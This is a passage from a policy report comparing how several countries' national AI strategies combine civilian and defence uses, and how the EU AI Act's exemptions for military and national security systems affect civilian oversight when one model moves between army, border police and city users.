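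France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has real powers over civilian uses of AI, and the EU's AI Act also applies to them. Grantland and colleagues are more worried about military uses. They see a risk in relying on AI to support decisions where France has not clearly specified standards for audits, tests and oversight.

### The United Kingdom and Canada: separate strategies with links

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) is separate from the National AI Strategy, but in its foreword Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, called it "a key element" of the national strategy. The ministry put no one in charge of defence AI as a whole. Head office sets policy, one unit writes the rules for adoption, a Defence AI Centre handles research and technical questions, and each part of the armed forces chooses the AI that suits it.

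The separation is weaker in industry. The UK Ministry of Defence promised to encourage civilian companies to invest in AI research useful for defence, to exchange staff with them and to give them easier access to its data. It said it would follow the values of the society it serves. The strategy's effect on civilian oversight depends on what those companies do with a model or dataset that started in defence, and whether they may discuss it with a civilian regulator.

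In 2026 Britain expanded its military AI plans but kept its civilian and military strategies in separate documents. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the new Defence Investment Plan sets aside more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030. In August the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. In return, Ukraine gets support from Britain's AI industry, much of which is civilian. A September agreement with the United States covers both defence AI and the protection of critical infrastructure. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the government uses military AI. They worry about unsafe weapons and dependence on American technology, and do not claim that civilian regulators have been weakened. The government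 has also given some civilian research bodies security work, which a comparison of strategies would miss.

Canada links the two sectors more precisely. The AI strategy of the Department of National Defence and the Canadian Armed Forces (DND/CAF) aims to make them an "AI-enabled organization" by 2030. It lists the civilian policies with which it aligns, including the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy and the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment before they automate decisions about people. Because the defence strategy names this rule, an auditor or a member of parliament can ask how DND/CAF applies it. However, "aligns with" does not mean "must comply with", and the wording leaves unclear whether the directive protects soldiers or job applicants.

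Canada's Defence Industrial Strategy of February 2026 brought the civilian and defence sectors closer. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* (2026), a commentary from a Canadian research organisation, describes it as joining national and economic security "at the hip". The government wants Canadian companies to win 70% of defence contracts, up from 43%, and it wants to build large domestic firms in dual-use technologies, including AI. Some of those firms will presumably also sell to hospitals and tax offices. Signal49 welcomes the money but asks for safeguards and human oversight throughout. It also suggests that the defence department consider how Canada could keep a sovereign language model. If the department adopted the idea, the two sectors would share suppliers and also a model, as South Korea plans for its own.

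### The five answers side by side

| | Who steers | What the government pools | Who reviews civilian uses | What is exempt | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A committee under the president, with a defence subcommittee | Compute, data and a base model | The data protection authority and the science ministry | The AI Basic Act leaves out AI used only for defence or national security | AI law in force January 2026, combined plan February 2026, defence model due 2027 |
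| United States | White House science, AI and national security advisers; since October 2026 also a task force under the intelligence director | Emergency access to private compute for the Pentagon | The agencies themselves; no general AI regulator | National security systems fall outside the budget office's rules for agencies | Combined plan in 2025 with no general federal AI law |
| France | Separate civilian and military bodies | Little by design, though the sectors share a supplier | The CNIL | The EU's AI Act leaves out AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes | Defence on the priority list in 2018, military strategy in 2019, AI Act in 2024 |
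| United Kingdom | Civilian departments, and several defence units with no single owner | Industry links, staff exchange and some defence data | The data protection authority and sector regulators | Data protection law has a national security exemption; no general AI law | Civilian strategy in 2021, defence strategy in 2022 |
| Canada | Separate civilian and defence departments | Support for dual-use companies | Departments through impact assessments, and the privacy commissioner | No general AI law; the defence strategy promises alignment with civilian rules | Civilian strategy in 2017, directive in 2019, defence AI strategy by 2024, industrial strategy in 2026 |

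Of the five countries, South Korea combines civilian, defence and internal security uses of AI the most and has a general AI law, while the United States combines them less and has no such law. Among these five, how much a country combines these uses is therefore a poor indicator of how strong its civilian rules are, although five countries are far too few to show a general pattern.

Canada and South Korea differ more clearly in the timing of their civilian rules and AI strategies. Canada had a directive on automated decisions years before its defence AI strategy, so the defence department had a civilian rule to refer to. South Korea's law came into force only a month before the committee approved the plan, and the plan already proposes to amend it. South Korea's regulators have to learn how to enforce the law while the government is changing it, which is harder than applying a settled law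 to a new defence project.

### What comparisons of strategies have found

Few comparisons look at civilian and defence policy together. UNIDIR found that most national AI policies barely mention defence, which suggests that combined strategies like those of South Korea and the United States are unusual. The 2026 study of AI governance in twenty middle powers excluded defence, so it could not show whether defence planning affects civilian rules.

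Grantland and colleagues, student fellows at Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, studied military AI in the United States, China, Russia, France, the United Kingdom and India for UNIDIR. Their April 2026 paper is preliminary and relies heavily on government statements, press reports and think tank studies. They find that competition between great powers, above all between the United States and China, drives much of the policy. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit on responsible military AI signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not.

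Grantland and colleagues also note that in 2023 the Biden administration issued a political declaration on military AI, which the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and all EU states joined. Under the declaration, states should make the data, design and documentation of military AI "auditable by their relevant defence personnel". All five countries therefore accepted a standard under which the armed forces audit themselves. This is reasonable for a missile, but if a base model also runs in hospitals, the state may have a thorough audit of it that the health regulator has no right to read.

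The six-country sample includes only three of the five countries in the table, and none of the six has a plan as integrated as South Korea's. The comparison covers how governments regard military AI, so it can show that American policy became less multilateral, but not whether a privacy regulator lost staff or access.

### What a published strategy cannot show

A national strategy can omit the most important uses of AI. Grantland and colleagues report that the US military used Claude, a model from Anthropic, in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the former Venezuelan leader. They call it the first AI used in a classified American military operation. Anthropic's terms of use forbid violent uses, and the company declined to comment. The Action Plan of July 2025 did not disclose which commercial model would be used or on what terms. Anthropic also sells its models to schools and businesses,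 whose regulators would learn of the military use only from the news.

Governments can also attach classified annexes to public documents, as the Biden administration did with its October 2024 national security memorandum on AI. Outside readers know that this annex exists but not whether it changes the commitments in the public text. With other strategies, they cannot tell whether there is an annex. A short defence chapter is therefore hard to interpret, because the government may plan little or may have written the rest elsewhere.

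Silence about safeguards is just as ambiguous, because a data protection law remains in force even if a defence strategy never mentions it. Nor do frequent references to trust create a regulator. The meaning of the word also varies within a single strategy. In the defence part of the Korean plan, trustworthiness mostly means that a system resists attack and works in the field, while in the part on ethics it means that companies are open and fair to the people their systems affect. Counting how often a strategy uses such words would miss this difference.

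Strategies also become outdated quickly. Britain has had four prime ministers since the Johnson government published its defence AI strategy, and Canada's defence strategy predates the industrial strategy that now determines where much of the money goes. South Korea's plan has firmer deadlines than the others, but some of them passed within months without the promised result. Written deadlines are still useful because members of parliament can ask the minister why they were missed.

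## The strategies of Ukraine, Türkiye and Serbia

Ukraine, Türkiye and Serbia are the three countries in this comparison that analysts often class as hybrid regimes. Ukraine has a detailed draft strategy that puts defence first. Türkiye's president issued an action plan for 2026–2030 by circular in August 2026. In January 2025, Serbia's government adopted a strategy for 2025–2030 that appears to be civilian.

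### Where Ukraine's strategy stands

Digital Nation wrote the first draft of Ukraine's AI strategy with the country's Ministry of Digital Transformation, and the Estonian, British and French governments and the EU helped pay for the work. The ministry took comments on the draft until 14 April 2026. In June it published a revised version, *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року*, for a second round of comments.

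The Cabinet had apparently not adopted the strategy by early December 2026. The June version has blanks for the date and number of the Cabinet's order, and dev.ua's *AI Factory", 30,000 specialists and 500 times more powerful calculations* describes the Cabinet as still preparing to approve it. The same order would approve the strategy's implementation plan, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Операційний план заходів з реалізації у 2026-2028 роках Стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту* (2026). The plan contains 63 measures, but their deadlines are not binding until the Cabinet signs the order. One deadline has already passed. The defence and interior ministries, the Security Service (Ukraine's domestic intelligence agency) and the staff of the National Security and Defence Council were to appoint senior officials responsible for AI by September 2026.

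The second consultation ran from 15 to 30 June and drew a single respondent, the telecoms association TELAS, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's report on the results. No rights group, university or hospital took part. South Korea's plan drew 559 comments, though the comparison is imperfect because Ukrainians had already been able to comment in the spring.

The ministry accepted two of TELAS's three proposals. It agreed that it should name the state's dependence on foreign cloud services as a threat, and that a future AI regulator should not duplicate the powers of other state bodies. It refused to add that state platforms must not monopolise the market, because competition law already covers this. The clause on duplication is sensible, but it could narrow the regulator's remit, because a security agency that already reviews a system could argue that the regulator should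 not review it too.

### Defence first, law last

Ukraine's draft strategy moves from defence to civilian services and then to exports. In the first stage, the Ministry of Digital Transformation treats defence as "a catalyst for national potential" and concentrates on drones, geospatial intelligence, cyber defence and logistics. The second stage covers energy, farming and public services.

The ministry gives no dates for these stages, and they overlap. Ukraine has used AI in combat since 2022, while the civilian targets start immediately. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation wants the state's online portal to offer 50 AI-based services by 2028, up from one in 2026. It also wants three-quarters of pupils and students to have AI learning tools by 2028.

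Under the legal timetable, the government relies from 2026 to 2028 on voluntary codes, standards, procurement rules and a "sandbox", in which companies test products under official supervision. A binding AI law and a single digital regulator follow between 2028 and 2030. Defence use and much of the civilian use therefore come well before binding law.

AI use in Ukrainian health care could spread well before the rules for it are in place. The state's electronic health system holds more than 5 billion records on over 34 million patients. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine expects 200 health organisations to use AI by 2028, but its deadline for a health roadmap that includes rules for ethical use is December 2030. The roadmap may come sooner, because the operational plan calls for at least five sector roadmaps by the end of 2027 and includes the health ministry among those writing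 them.

### The defence measures

Fourteen of the 63 measures are about defence and national security, and the defence ministry leads or shares nearly all of them. The dates below come from the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's June plan. One defence measure, a training programme for soldiers who use AI, has no date.

| Due | Defence and security | Law and civilian safeguards |
|---|---|---|
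| September 2026 | Senior AI officials in the main security bodies | None |
| December 2026 | Defence funding programme, Defence AI Factory, units that label secret data, security assessment for state AI projects | AI bill goes to the Cabinet |
| December 2027 | Shared store of military data, closed repository of code and models, talent programme, defence ethics group | Transparency panel, web page for voluntary rights assessments |
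| June 2028 | None | Bill on the regulator goes to the Cabinet |
| December 2028 | Decision-support system for commanders, analysis system for military data, export rules for dual-use products, links with EU and NATO programmes | At least ten national standards, classification of AI systems by risk |

The right-hand column lists mostly preparations. A bill that reaches the Cabinet in June 2028 still has to pass parliament, and the regulator then needs a head, staff and premises.

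The plan contains many defence measures, but it orders them with some care. The ethics group, which the defence ministry runs with the foreign and interior ministries, is due a year before the decision-support system for commanders. It will write recommendations and train commanders and operators. However, every ministry in the group has an interest in the systems, and the plan gives the group no power to stop any of them.

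The defence targets also call for the time between confirming a need at the front and fielding an AI system to fall below twelve weeks by 2028 and below eight by 2030. That is reasonable for a drone that must get past new Russian jamming, but would be a poor target for software that decides who receives a disability payment. The draft does not apply it to such software, but wartime habits could still spread, because the ministry wants to carry over the teams and working methods that the war produced into civilian projects.

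Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation changed the timetable between spring and June. All twelve defence measures in its first plan, the *Operational Plan of measures for implementation in 2026–2028*, kept their dates in the June version, but the ministry postponed the bill on the regulator by a year, from June 2027 to June 2028. It also postponed the national standards by a year, to December 2028, although, according to the strategy, nobody can certify high-risk AI systems without them. Ministries now have until December 2028, instead of June 2027, to approve plans for using AI in their own offices, so the delays affected civilian work in general.

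### The Defence AI Factory and civilian markets

The Defence AI Factory is a programme to support companies. The defence ministry would run it with the Ministry of Digital Transformation, the General Staff and a state innovation fund to coordinate developers, the armed forces and private firms. Alongside it, a data coordination centre would arrange secure exchanges of military data within Ukraine and with allies. The battlefield data agreement with Britain is an early example of such an exchange. The digital ministry also promises companies rapid accreditation of their products on shared platforms.

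The digital ministry and its state enterprise, Diia, are to build the state's other "AI Factory", the computing complex for defence and civilian users, by December 2028. The country's total computing capacity for AI should rise from only 0.1 petaflops in 2026 to 50 in 2030.

Military and civilian models and code, by contrast, stay partly separate. Military developers get a closed repository for vetted companies only, while civilian developers get an open one. The digital ministry also promises to release at least one large Ukrainian language model under an open licence by December 2026. This helps oversight because universities and journalists can test the model without the state's permission. They can still inspect the civilian original if the army later adapts a copy in secret.

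The technology transfer plan would let companies sell "battle-tested technologies to civilian markets". The June plan would support this with flexible export controls and a licensing system by the end of 2028. The defence ministry, the innovation fund, the Security Service and the export control service share the task. They can judge whether a sale would reveal a secret or help an enemy, but none is responsible for assessing whether a tracking system built for the front is suitable for a shopping centre or a school. The measure doesn't require an impact assessment when a product moves to the civilian market.

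That gap matters only if no other law fills it. An AI law modelled on the EU's would apply to a former military product once a company sold it for civilian use. Much depends on whether parliament passes the law before the first licences are issued, and the draft allows either order.

### The safeguards, before and after June

Some of Ukraine's safeguards already exist, all of them voluntary or advisory. Besides the HUDERIA assessments in several public bodies, 14 companies have signed a code of conduct, the government has published ten sets of guidelines for fields such as education and law, and the sandbox has 20 projects.

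The most important promises were in the spring draft. The Ministry of Digital Transformation offered people an "unconditional right" to challenge automated decisions. It also promised a transparency standard that would require public bodies to register the AI tools they use, and set a target of completing formal risk assessments for 70% of high-risk systems by 2028 and all of them by 2030.

The June version is weaker on each point. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine removed the right to challenge decisions from its description of the "agentic state", in which AI agents handle much of the routine work of government. It kept a more general promise of effective ways to protect rights and obtain compensation by 2030. It also kept the transparency panel and the target that all public-sector AI systems should carry transparency information by 2030, but the expected results no longer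 include the obligation to register tools. The table that included a target for risk assessments no longer has one.

The ministry's cuts to the draft did not measurably reduce oversight, because Ukraine never had the safeguards that were removed. There is also no evidence that defence officials asked for the cuts. Governments that shorten a draft often remove whatever would be hardest to deliver. However, the English translation of the spring draft describes more generous rights than the Cabinet is likely to approve.

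### Security bodies inside the civilian plan

The June plan adds one mandatory check on civilian AI, which security bodies would run. By December 2026, the state communications security service, the Security Service and the digital ministry are to approve rules that classify training datasets by sensitivity and require a security assessment before any state AI project goes ahead. The measure is in the defence chapter, but its wording covers state projects in general, so a hospital's diagnostic tool would presumably need the assessment too.

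Checking how AI systems affect people's rights remains voluntary. A year after the security rules, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation will add a page to its website where developers can assess their own systems with HUDERIA. A tax office's model could therefore pass the only compulsory test, which covers security, and still treat self-employed women unfairly.

Security reviewers could still help civilian oversight. Russia attacks Ukrainian state systems constantly, and a leak of medical records would harm patients as much as a biased model would. The Security Service may also be the only body with enough specialists to test for such leaks. But its findings are likely to be secret, so patients, courts and members of parliament could not use them.

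Security bodies also help to write the general rules. The defence ministry is listed first among the bodies responsible for the national classification of AI systems by risk, followed by the digital ministry, the Security Service and the communications security service. Under the EU's AI Act, a system's risk class determines what its developer must do. Ukraine's version is supposed to take account of martial law and contain separate provisions for defence and security systems. The health, education and justice ministries have no part in this measure. The Security Service has a role in ten of the 63 measures. Six of these are outside the defence chapter, including guidance on responsible AI in research institutions.

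Parliament's human rights commissioner, who supervises data protection in Ukraine, has no role in any of them. This is probably the plan's clearest sign of how combining the sectors could affect civilian oversight. The commissioner keeps every existing power but will not help decide which systems count as risky.

### Who steers in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the digital ministry coordinates the AI strategy and the defence ministry coordinates its defence chapter. The country has no equivalent of South Korea's presidential committee. Digital State, a government website, reports that the Cabinet also made the digital ministry responsible for policy on AI, robotics and unmanned systems, including technology that strengthens national defence.

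The same ministry promotes AI, builds the computing complex, orders the language model, runs the transparency panel and the assessment page, and drafts both bills. It therefore judges its own projects, and would do so even if the strategy had no defence chapter. The strategy aims to address this through the single digital regulator, which should meet the EU's criteria for independence and receive a budget and expert staff.

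Funding for the strategy and plan is less certain. The Ministry of Digital Transformation told the Cabinet in its explanatory note that they need no additional budget funds. Each body is to pay for its measures from its existing allocation, or from foreign aid and EU programmes. This is a poor basis for funding a regulator that does not yet exist, and so has no allocation to draw on.

### Ukraine's case for this order

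The war is the obvious justification for the draft. Ukraine cannot wait for a regulator before it uses AI to intercept drones, and the war has left civilian services short of teachers and medical staff. The ministry argues that slow adoption is itself a risk, and says it intends to manage risks "rather than avoiding them". 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news outlet, introduced its June 2026 interview with Roman Kyslyi, the ministry's new head of AI, as an explanation of why Ukraine cannot be cautious. This reasoning is close to what securitisation theory predicts, although the threat to Ukraine's survival is plainly real.

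The war justifies the draft's military deadlines and explains why the government has few people to spare for regulation. It is a less convincing reason to make security assessments compulsory while leaving rights assessments voluntary, since both take staff time. The staff shortage could also have been a reason to introduce civilian AI more slowly.

The ministry's second argument is that Ukraine is moving towards European law. As a candidate for EU membership, Ukraine will eventually have to adopt the AI Act, and the European Commission will check whether it has done so. The United States and South Korea face no such outside pressure. The Council of Europe adds some pressure too. Ukraine signed the Council's convention on AI and human rights in May 2025, though the convention takes effect there only once parliament ratifies it. The Ukrainian government has also announced that AI is a priority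 for the first time in the Council's action plan for Ukraine, which runs from 2027 to 2030.

Alignment with EU law strengthens oversight of civilian AI but does little for defence, because the AI Act exempts military systems. It also takes effect late, since dozens of AI services may be running by the time the regulator opens. The plan does not require ministries to re-examine systems they introduced before the law. The delay will do limited harm if the AI law adds this requirement, but otherwise the regulator will inherit systems that nobody outside the government has reviewed.

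### Türkiye: strict duties under a presidential board

Türkiye's AI Action Plan 2026–2030, which the president issued as Presidential Circular 2026/9, gives control of AI policy to a board that the president chairs. This board decides the priorities, the resources and the ethical principles. A separate ethics board publishes guidelines.

South Korea's president also chairs the committee that approves AI ethics standards, so this arrangement is not limited to hybrid regimes. But that president faces stronger checks than Türkiye's. South Korea's parliament can refuse to change the country's AI law. In Türkiye, the president appoints and dismisses ministers without parliament's approval, and courts and journalists have less freedom to challenge the president's decisions.

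The ethics board could correct some of this if its members had secure posts and could publish criticism of the president's own projects. Who appoints them therefore matters more than how many guidelines they write. For comparison, parliament elects five of the nine members of Türkiye's data protection board, and the president appoints the other four. Even that split gives little protection when the president's allies control parliament. An ethics board appointed entirely by the president would be less independent still, and its guidelines would not oblige a ministry to stop anything.

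The plan's duties are demanding on paper. It would require impact assessments for high-impact systems and public summaries of the models. Britain has no general law that requires either, and the Canadian and American rules on assessments bind only government bodies. A Turkish claimant who could read a summary of the model behind a decision would have information that many British claimants lack.

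So far, these are only announcements. A presidential circular instructs the administration, but duties on private companies would probably need a statute. Someone must also define "high-impact", receive the assessments and penalise those who fail to submit them. That definition will largely determine whether the plan covers the police, the army and the intelligence service. The starting point is not promising, because Türkiye's data protection law already exempts much defence, security and intelligence work.

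Türkiye's presidency would be responsible for both civilian and defence AI even if the plan never mentioned weapons. The president also chairs the committee that decides on major arms purchases, and the state's defence procurement agency reports to the presidency. These are substantial responsibilities because Türkiye is a large exporter of drones. One office can therefore weigh a hospital project against a military one without any public document that compares them. A member of parliament who wanted to know whether defence had taken chips or engineers from the health service would learn more from the board's minutes than from the plan.

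### Serbia: security AI outside the roadmap

Serbia's strategy for 2025–2030, which follows a first strategy for 2020–2025, came from the ministry responsible for science and technology and mainly covers research, education, business and public services. It does not appear to set a programme for the army or the police, so Serbia probably does not have a combined roadmap.

The government has nonetheless sent the United Nations its views on how armies should use AI, in reply to a request to all member states. Unlike the national strategy, the reply is written for other governments. It sets no budget or deadline and gives no Serbian regulator the right to inspect anything. A Serbian member of parliament could quote it in a question to the defence minister, but would find little in the national strategy to follow it up with.

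Serbia's security uses of AI have grown even though its AI strategy does not cover them. The best-known case is the interior ministry's camera network in Belgrade, which began in 2019, the year the government adopted its first AI strategy. Civilian checks on such projects come from the country's data protection law, which is modelled on the EU's and enforced by an independent commissioner elected by parliament. Serbia's 2023 ethical guidelines for AI are not binding, and the government was working on an AI law when it adopted the current strategy.

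Serbia's separation of civilian strategy from security projects makes oversight harder. Readers of Ukraine's draft can learn that the Security Service will help set the security assessment for state AI projects, while the Serbian public has to learn about police systems from contracts, leaks and the commissioner's decisions. The separation also has an advantage, since no joint board gives the interior ministry a say over AI in schools or hospitals. Serbia is a useful comparison for Ukraine and Türkiye because, if Serbia's civilian regulators lose powers or staff, a combined roadmap cannot be the reason.

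### The three answers side by side

| | Who steers | What the government pools | Who reviews civilian uses | What is exempt | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine (draft) | The digital ministry, with the defence ministry in charge of the defence chapter | Planned computing capacity, and technology that moves from defence to civilian markets | Parliament's human rights commissioner for personal data; a digital regulator planned for 2028–2030 | Separate provisions planned for defence and security systems | AI in combat since 2022, draft strategy in 2026, AI law and regulator in 2028–2030 |
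| Türkiye | A board under the president | Priorities and resources, which one board decides | The data protection authority; an ethics board that issues guidelines | Data protection law exempts much defence, security and intelligence work | Plan in August 2026, with mandatory assessments to follow |
| Serbia | The ministry for science and technology | Computing for companies and researchers, with no declared military share | The data protection commissioner | Data protection law allows limits for national security | First strategy and police cameras in 2019, second strategy in 2025, AI law in preparation |

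Ukraine, Türkiye and Serbia had no general AI law in force when their governments wrote their strategies. The same was true of the United States, Britain and Canada, so the absence of a law does not distinguish hybrid regimes from democracies.

Ukraine and Türkiye differ most in what outsiders can check. Ukraine's ministry published two drafts, a list of responsible bodies with dates, and its replies to the only commenter, so outsiders can see that the regulator was delayed and the defence projects were not. Türkiye promises stronger duties, but outsiders have fewer ways to check whether the government fulfils them.

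## What laws and courts exempt

Ukraine's draft strategy promises separate provisions for defence and security systems, and most countries with AI or data protection laws already have some. Such provisions may exempt one weapons programme or much of the government's software, depending on whether lawmakers define the exemption by a system's purpose, operator or secrecy. The definition matters most when civilian and security users share a model, because the same software then has both exempt and non-exempt uses.

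### The EU's exemption and its limits

The EU's AI Act bases its exemption on what a system is used for, regardless of who uses it. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to an AI system "where and in so far" people sell, install or use it "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A contractor that runs software for an intelligence agency is exempt for that work, but a system is not exempt merely because a defence ministry owns it. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to this paragraph.

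Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, explains what happens when a system moves from one use to another, which Article 2(3) does not. If a police force or an aid agency takes over a military system, even temporarily, the Act applies and the new user has to make the system comply. If a company sells one system for both national security and policing, the Act applies from the start and the company is responsible for compliance. An army that adopts a civilian system is exempt for its own use. Justinas Lingevičius told Tech Policy Press that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems, which is true of its articles but not of the recital. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override an article.

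The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply these rules to examples. A company that offers police forces and intelligence agencies the same system for identifying people at a distance must make it comply with the Act, though an intelligence agency may still use it without being subject to the Act. The guidelines add that anyone who moves a military system to another purpose must verify that it complies before using it.

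Calling a product a defence system to escape the Act therefore works less well than a developer might expect. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so a brochure offering the product to city police would count against the developer. The label works better for a company that sells only to armies and intelligence agencies, because a regulator may never see its brochures.

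Article 2(3) exempts "AI systems", whereas the Act's exemption for scientific research covers "AI systems or AI models". On a literal reading, a company that sells a base model in the EU keeps its duties for that model, such as documenting how it trained it, even if an army builds a targeting assistant on top. An army that trains a model only for itself has no such duties because it never places the model on the market. A sovereign model that a company also sells to hospitals would thus stay within the Act, which is a modest argument for sharing models between military and civilian users.

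### Lighter duties for police and border agencies

The Act covers police forces, because its definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security. According to the European Commission, it also covers Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency. They have lighter transparency duties instead of an exemption.

Public authorities that use a high-risk AI system must normally register it in a public EU database. For systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control, the EU AI Act (2024) requires less information and puts the entry in a secure section closed to the public. When a police, immigration or asylum authority is itself the provider of such a system, Article 78 of the Act keeps the technical documentation on that authority's premises. The supervisor can demand immediate access, but only staff with the right security clearance may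 read it.

A supervisor with security-cleared staff loses little under these rules, but one without such staff has a legal power it cannot use. People who depend on publication lose the most. A lawyer for someone refused entry at the border cannot look up whether a model was involved, and a member of parliament cannot count the systems in use. These provisions have been in the Act from the start, so they do not take away anything people had before, but they do mean that the public can learn more about a hospital's system for ranking emergency patients than about a border guard's system for ranking travellers.

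It can also be difficult to tell whether a system is exempt, because national security is exempt and public security is not, yet a camera search for a suspected bomber could serve either. Verfassungsblog, a site for legal debate, says this difficulty may limit the exemption's effect, as may other laws that apply to the same systems. It also says the difficulty is likely to create legal uncertainty, which could give a regulator grounds to question an agency and the agency grounds to refuse to answer.

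### When the duties start

Most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems are not yet in force. Its bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since 2 February 2025, and its general start date was 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to start on that date for a list of sensitive uses, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers said they did this because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

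PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a report on the deal behind the amendment, lists education, employment, law enforcement and border management among the uses whose rules take effect in December 2027. Schools and police forces therefore got the same delay. The delay reduces what regulators can enforce for now, but it is not a concession to defence.

If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use when the high-risk duties begin, they apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Older AI components of the EU's shared databases for borders, visas and policing have until the end of 2030. A border force that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without the high-risk duties, though data protection law and the Act's bans would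 still apply.

### One model, three users

Suppose the army of an EU country commissions an image-recognition model in 2026 to find people and vehicles in drone footage. In 2028 the border police start using it to spot people crossing at night, and in 2029 a city traffic office uses it to watch road junctions.

While only the army uses the model, the AI Act does not apply. The army follows its own procurement and testing rules, and must carry out a legal review if the model forms part of a new weapon. The army can classify the contract, the acceptance tests and any legal review. A civilian regulator has no right to see these documents and may not know that the model exists. The Act also does not require anyone to record where the training images came from.

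The exemption ends when the border police take over the model, because detecting people for border control is one of the high-risk uses that the Act lists. The border police then need risk management, activity logs, human supervision and technical documentation that describes the training data. As a public body, they must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they deploy the model, and EU data protection rules for police work require a separate impact assessment. For this kind of use, the Act lets the provider check its own compliance without an outside certifier. The model's register entry goes into the non-public section.

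The border police will struggle most with the training data, which they did not collect. Under the European Union's July amendment, when someone turns a system into a high-risk one, its original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways it fails, and give access for testing. A provider that fails to do so can now be fined. However, this duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a defence contractor could put that in every contract. The contractor could also argue that it was never a provider under the Act because its sale to the army was exempt, a point the text does not settle.

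If the contractor and the army both refuse to help, the regulator cannot find out where the army filmed, who appears in the images, whether the people who labelled them treated some groups as hostile, or which failures soldiers reported. It can still test the model on new footage to measure how often the model misses children or mistakes animals for people. It can also object that the documentation is incomplete and order the border police to stop using the model. The power to give that order is probably the strongest it has left.

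The traffic office cannot claim the exemption, since the EU Court of Justice has ruled that road safety is not national security. Its duties may still be lighter than those of the border police. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing road traffic. Since July 2026, this no longer includes systems that serve only purposes such as efficiency or convenience, unless a failure would endanger people. A model that controls traffic lights would probably be high-risk, while one that only counts cars for a yearly report would not. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives practical examples for less obvious cases.

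Even if the traffic model is high-risk, the city does not have to carry out the Act's fundamental rights assessment or enter its use in the EU database, because the Act exempts critical infrastructure, including road traffic, from both duties. Data protection law may then be the main check. If the cameras monitor public places on a large scale and capture identifiable people, the General Data Protection Regulation requires the city, rather than the border police, to write an impact assessment.

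By this stage the army has the model's test results, the border police have its technical documentation, and the city has an assessment that may start in 2029. The data protection authority can find out what the city does with the pictures, but the city cannot look up the border police's entry in the register. An equality body that suspects discrimination can request documents under the amended Act through the authority that supervises AI products. This covers only documents created or kept under the Act, which do not include the army's test reports. The equality body keeps any direct powers it has under other laws.

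According to the amendment's preamble, the extra time for older systems depends on when the first unit of the same "type and model" reached the EU market or went into service. A supplier might claim that the army's 2026 copy was the first unit, which would give the border police's unchanged copy until August 2030 to comply. A regulator could answer that an exempt military delivery does not count. A court may have to decide, and until then the border police would have a reason not to alter the model, even to correct its faults.

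### The dispute over when to review

In March 2026 Tech Policy Press reported a disagreement about military and national security systems that move into civilian use. Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argued that assessing them at that point is too late, because regulators cannot then fully examine how the developers collected the data, how they trained the model or what they assumed. Ajanovic wants bans, safeguards and oversight for military and national security systems themselves.

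Emanuele Gambula, a lawyer at the legal research group Lexify, said military AI is already governed by procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Frank Slijper of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, was sceptical because military AI changes constantly and would need continuous monitoring to keep meeting civilian requirements. Slijper also warned that military developers may train systems on data that would not meet EU standards.

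Gambula's reply is convincing about whether anyone has tested the model, but Ajanovic's objection is about what a civilian regulator can examine. A certificate is of little use to a regulator who is not allowed to read the report behind it. Military tests also would not show how often the model mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian or wrongly flags people with darker skin.

Ajanovic overstates the problem for faults that a regulator can measure from outside. A good civilian test will reveal a biased error rate whatever the army kept secret, though it will not reveal where the data came from or whether the people in it consented. The timing is also less bad than "too late" suggests, because the Commission's guidelines call for a check before the new use begins, when it can still be refused. Slijper's point about updates is harder to answer. A significant change after the civilian review can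 trigger a new one, but this depends on someone telling the civilian user what the military developers changed.

An army could meet much of Ajanovic's concern without putting its weapons under a civilian regulator. It could require contractors to record where training data came from and open those records to cleared civilian inspectors if the system ever leaves military use. No case yet settles the argument, because the Act's high-risk duties had not begun, so no former military system could have gone through the review.

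### The Court of Justice and national security

Before the AI Act, governments had argued that EU law could not apply to security work, because the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this argument on 6 October 2020, in two judgments about telephone and internet records.

The EU's Court of Justice held in *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net* that a national measure does not fall outside EU law simply because its purpose is to protect national security. The first case concerned a British requirement that telecoms companies give intelligence agencies bulk records of who contacted whom, when and from where. EU law still applied to Britain during its transition out of the Union. The second concerned French and Belgian rules that made companies keep such records for all their customers.

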